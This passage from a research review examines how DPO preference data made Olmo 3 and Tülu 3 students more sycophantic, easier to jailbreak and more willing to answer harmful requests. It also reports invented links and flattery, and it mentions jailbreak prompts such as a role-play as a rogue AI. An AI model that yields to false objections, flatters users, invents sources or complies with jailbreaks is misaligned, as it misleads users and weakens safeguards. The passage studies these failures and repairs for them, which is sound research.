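Olmo 3 can't have learned to give in the way the example with 1,000 conversations describes, because its preference data contains almost no such conversations. Only 4% of the pairs have several turns. Blank and colleagues found 11 of these in which the user corrected a fact, and the user was usually asking for something the model had missed.

They also checked whether the data rewards agreement in general. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated how strongly each answer endorses the user's view, without knowing which answer was chosen. About 6% of the chosen answers showed agreement, as did about 6% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Taken at face value, the pairs would train the student to correct mistaken users.

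If a small group of pairs were responsible, removing them should help. Blank and colleagues looked for such a group with a method from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Xiao and Aranguri:

1. Record the model's internal activations on the test conversations before and after DPO, and take the average difference as the direction in which its behaviour changed.
2. For each training pair, subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one.
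3. Remove the pairs whose difference points most nearly in the direction found in the first step.

Removing up to 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophantic agreement. A second method ranked the size-labelled pairs by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one. With Olmo 3's training settings, the top 25,000 pairs made a student no more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did. The same selection did make a student more sycophantic than random pairs did when applied to an older preference dataset, which did not come from a single pair of generators.

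The rate grew steadily with the amount of data instead:

| Random size-labelled pairs | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers dropped | 12.5% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 33.0% |

Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the whole dataset. A random 75,000 pairs reach about the same level as the full Olmo 3 data, so a filter would have to discard most pairs to make much difference.

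It is still unknown what carries the signal. The log-ratio formula describes answers to the prompts in the data, and the student has to generalise from those to users' objections. One possibility, which Blank and colleagues did not test, is that the pairs teach the student to respond more closely to whatever the user has just written. This is usually good, and a 32B model probably does it better than a 0.6B model. But when the latest message is a false objection, a more responsive student might change its answer. This would also explain why the student's rate followed model size with Qwen3 14B and 4B.

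The small model's resistance to objections may not be a strength either. In a further test where the user names a specific wrong option, Qwen3 0.6B gives in 59.1% of the time, slightly more than the 32B model's 54.0%. Perhaps the small model tends to repeat its answer unless the user supplies another one. Olmo 3 7B already gives in to 97.5% of these objections after SFT, and DPO hardly changes that rate. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the size-labelled pairs from Qwen3 lowered its rate from 71.4% to 59.7%.

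The study also leaves out questions that the model first gets wrong, so a student that had become more willing to revise any answer, including its mistakes, would score as more sycophantic.

Blank and colleagues recommend choosing generators that give in about equally often, and suggest doing this by having a judge select answers from a large pool of models. The judged pairs support this only in part, since they still raised Olmo 3's rate of giving in from 12.5% to 21.1%. Capable models tend to be more sycophantic, so a judge that picks the best answers will often pick theirs. Developers could at least measure each generator's rate before building the dataset, because the OLMo 2 family shows that a larger model doesn't always give in more often.

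### Resistance to jailbreaks

Safety can change in a similar way. Geng and colleagues tested their Tülu 3 students on six safety benchmarks. XSTest, HarmBench and WildGuardTest measure whether a model refuses unsafe requests. Do-Anything-Now, JailbreakTrigger and WildJailbreakTest measure whether it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Higher scores are safer. The second column shows the chosen generator's average on the jailbreak tests minus the rejected generator's.

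| Preference data | Chosen generator's lead on jailbreaks | Student's refusal score | Student's jailbreak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | +4.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | +6.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | −13.5 | 96.3 | 74.7 |

Training barely affected how often the students refused plain unsafe requests, but all of them became easier to jailbreak. The worst result came from Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pair that gave the best average on general benchmarks. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is because the 3B model is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so that the contrast points the wrong way. The separate tests fit this explanation:

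| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Student before DPO | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Anything-Now | 49.0 | 77.7 | 87.7 | 62.3 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 67.8 | 82.0 | 96.0 | 83.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 56.0 | 53.6 | 86.6 | 78.8 |

The student lost most where the 3B model trails furthest behind the 1.5B model, and least where it is slightly ahead.

The contrast between the chosen and rejected generators can't explain all the results. The student's WildJailbreakTest score fell by almost 8 points even though the chosen generator did better on that test than the rejected one. Llama 3.2 3B resists Do-Anything-Now prompts better than the 1B model (95.0 versus 87.0), yet the student trained on that pair fell from 87.7 to 73.0. The original Tülu 3 data lowered safety more than two of the three small-model pairs did, although GPT-4o labelled it. Geng and colleagues therefore suspect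 the prompts, which all four datasets share, and think they may not bring out useful differences in safety.

### Predicting what Olmo's data will teach

For Olmo 3, researchers have looked for the cause in the preference data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), mostly from the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to predict what DPO would teach a model before training it. They studied Dolci, the public dataset that contains Olmo 3's size-labelled and judged pairs.

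Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations down into many features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a refusal or a religious text. The method has five steps:

1. Run the SFT model over both answers in every pair and record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to appear together.
3. Group pairs whose answers cover similar topics, regardless of which answer was chosen.
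4. For each group of pairs, check whether a group of features appears more in the chosen or the rejected answers than it does elsewhere in the dataset.
5. Have a language model describe the strongest results in words, and read examples to check them.

The score in the fourth step is

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B_k}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B_k}[u_{i,m}]$$

where $B_k$ is a group of pairs and $u_{i,m}$ measures how much more the features in group $m$ appear in the chosen answer of pair $i$ than in the rejected one. Suppose that refusals score −0.3 among pairs about crime stories and 0 elsewhere. The score is then −0.3, which predicts that the student will refuse such requests less often.

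Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after DPO. On prompts from the dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. Predictions from a version of the method that starts from particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%.

Subtracting the rest of the dataset removes differences that occur everywhere, such as longer chosen answers, so the score is better at finding problems in one part of the data than problems spread evenly over all of it. Sycophantic agreement seems to be spread evenly.

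### More harmful requests answered

The method found a group of pairs in which the chosen answer complies with an unsafe request and the rejected one refuses. In an example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI that finds a dealer for a certain substance, and the chosen answer complies.

As predicted, DPO made models from 7 to 70 billion parameters less likely to refuse harmful requests on safety benchmarks. In one case, a user asked how a character in a thriller had made a handgun fully automatic. The SFT model refused, while the DPO model tried to help. DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests, which is an improvement, so it seems to have made the models less likely to refuse requests of any kind.

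Bhalla and colleagues compared several repairs. The simplest is to remove the offending pairs, but that only stops the data from teaching the behaviour. Reward shaping can go further. It changes the reward that training aims for to

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

where $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows an unwanted trait and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. For a trait that the developer wants, such as refusing harmful requests, the sign is reversed. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones, and the models kept much of DPO's gain on general benchmarks.

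Other problems were harder to repair. DPO taught the model to add links to answers on sensitive topics, and almost all of them were invented. It also taught the model to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. The repairs partly reduced both behaviors, but only the reduction in links was statistically reliable.

Goodfire found little change in sycophancy outside physics. This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues' result, but the two groups used different tests. The model already scored high on Goodfire's sycophancy benchmarks after SFT, so DPO had less room to raise the score. Blank and colleagues also found little change when the objection named a wrong option, because Olmo 3 was already giving in to nearly all such objections.

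### Weak negatives or particular pairs

Bhalla and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to a subset of Dolci's pairs, not to weak-model negatives in general or to the whole dataset, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) attributes only part of the change to those pairs. The analysis groups pairs by content, not by which model generated the answers. The refusals among the rejected answers could therefore come from Qwen3 0.6B, or from other models in the judged half, where GPT-4.1 may have given a higher score to an answer that complied.

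Preference training can cause this kind of damage even when the pairs are not labelled by model size. Xiao and Aranguri found that DPO on OLMo 2's pairs, which were labelled by a judge, also made that model comply with some harmful requests when the prompt contained distracting material. Removing 30,000 of the 378,341 pairs, about 8%, reduced this behaviour by 63%, whereas removing twice as many pairs from Olmo 3's data had no effect on sycophantic agreement.

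A developer can therefore find and remove at least some of the pairs that weaken refusals, but may have to change the generators to prevent sycophantic agreement. Researchers could measure how much weak negatives contribute to the loss of safety by training a separate student on each half of Dolci and comparing the students' refusals, as Blank and colleagues did for sycophancy.
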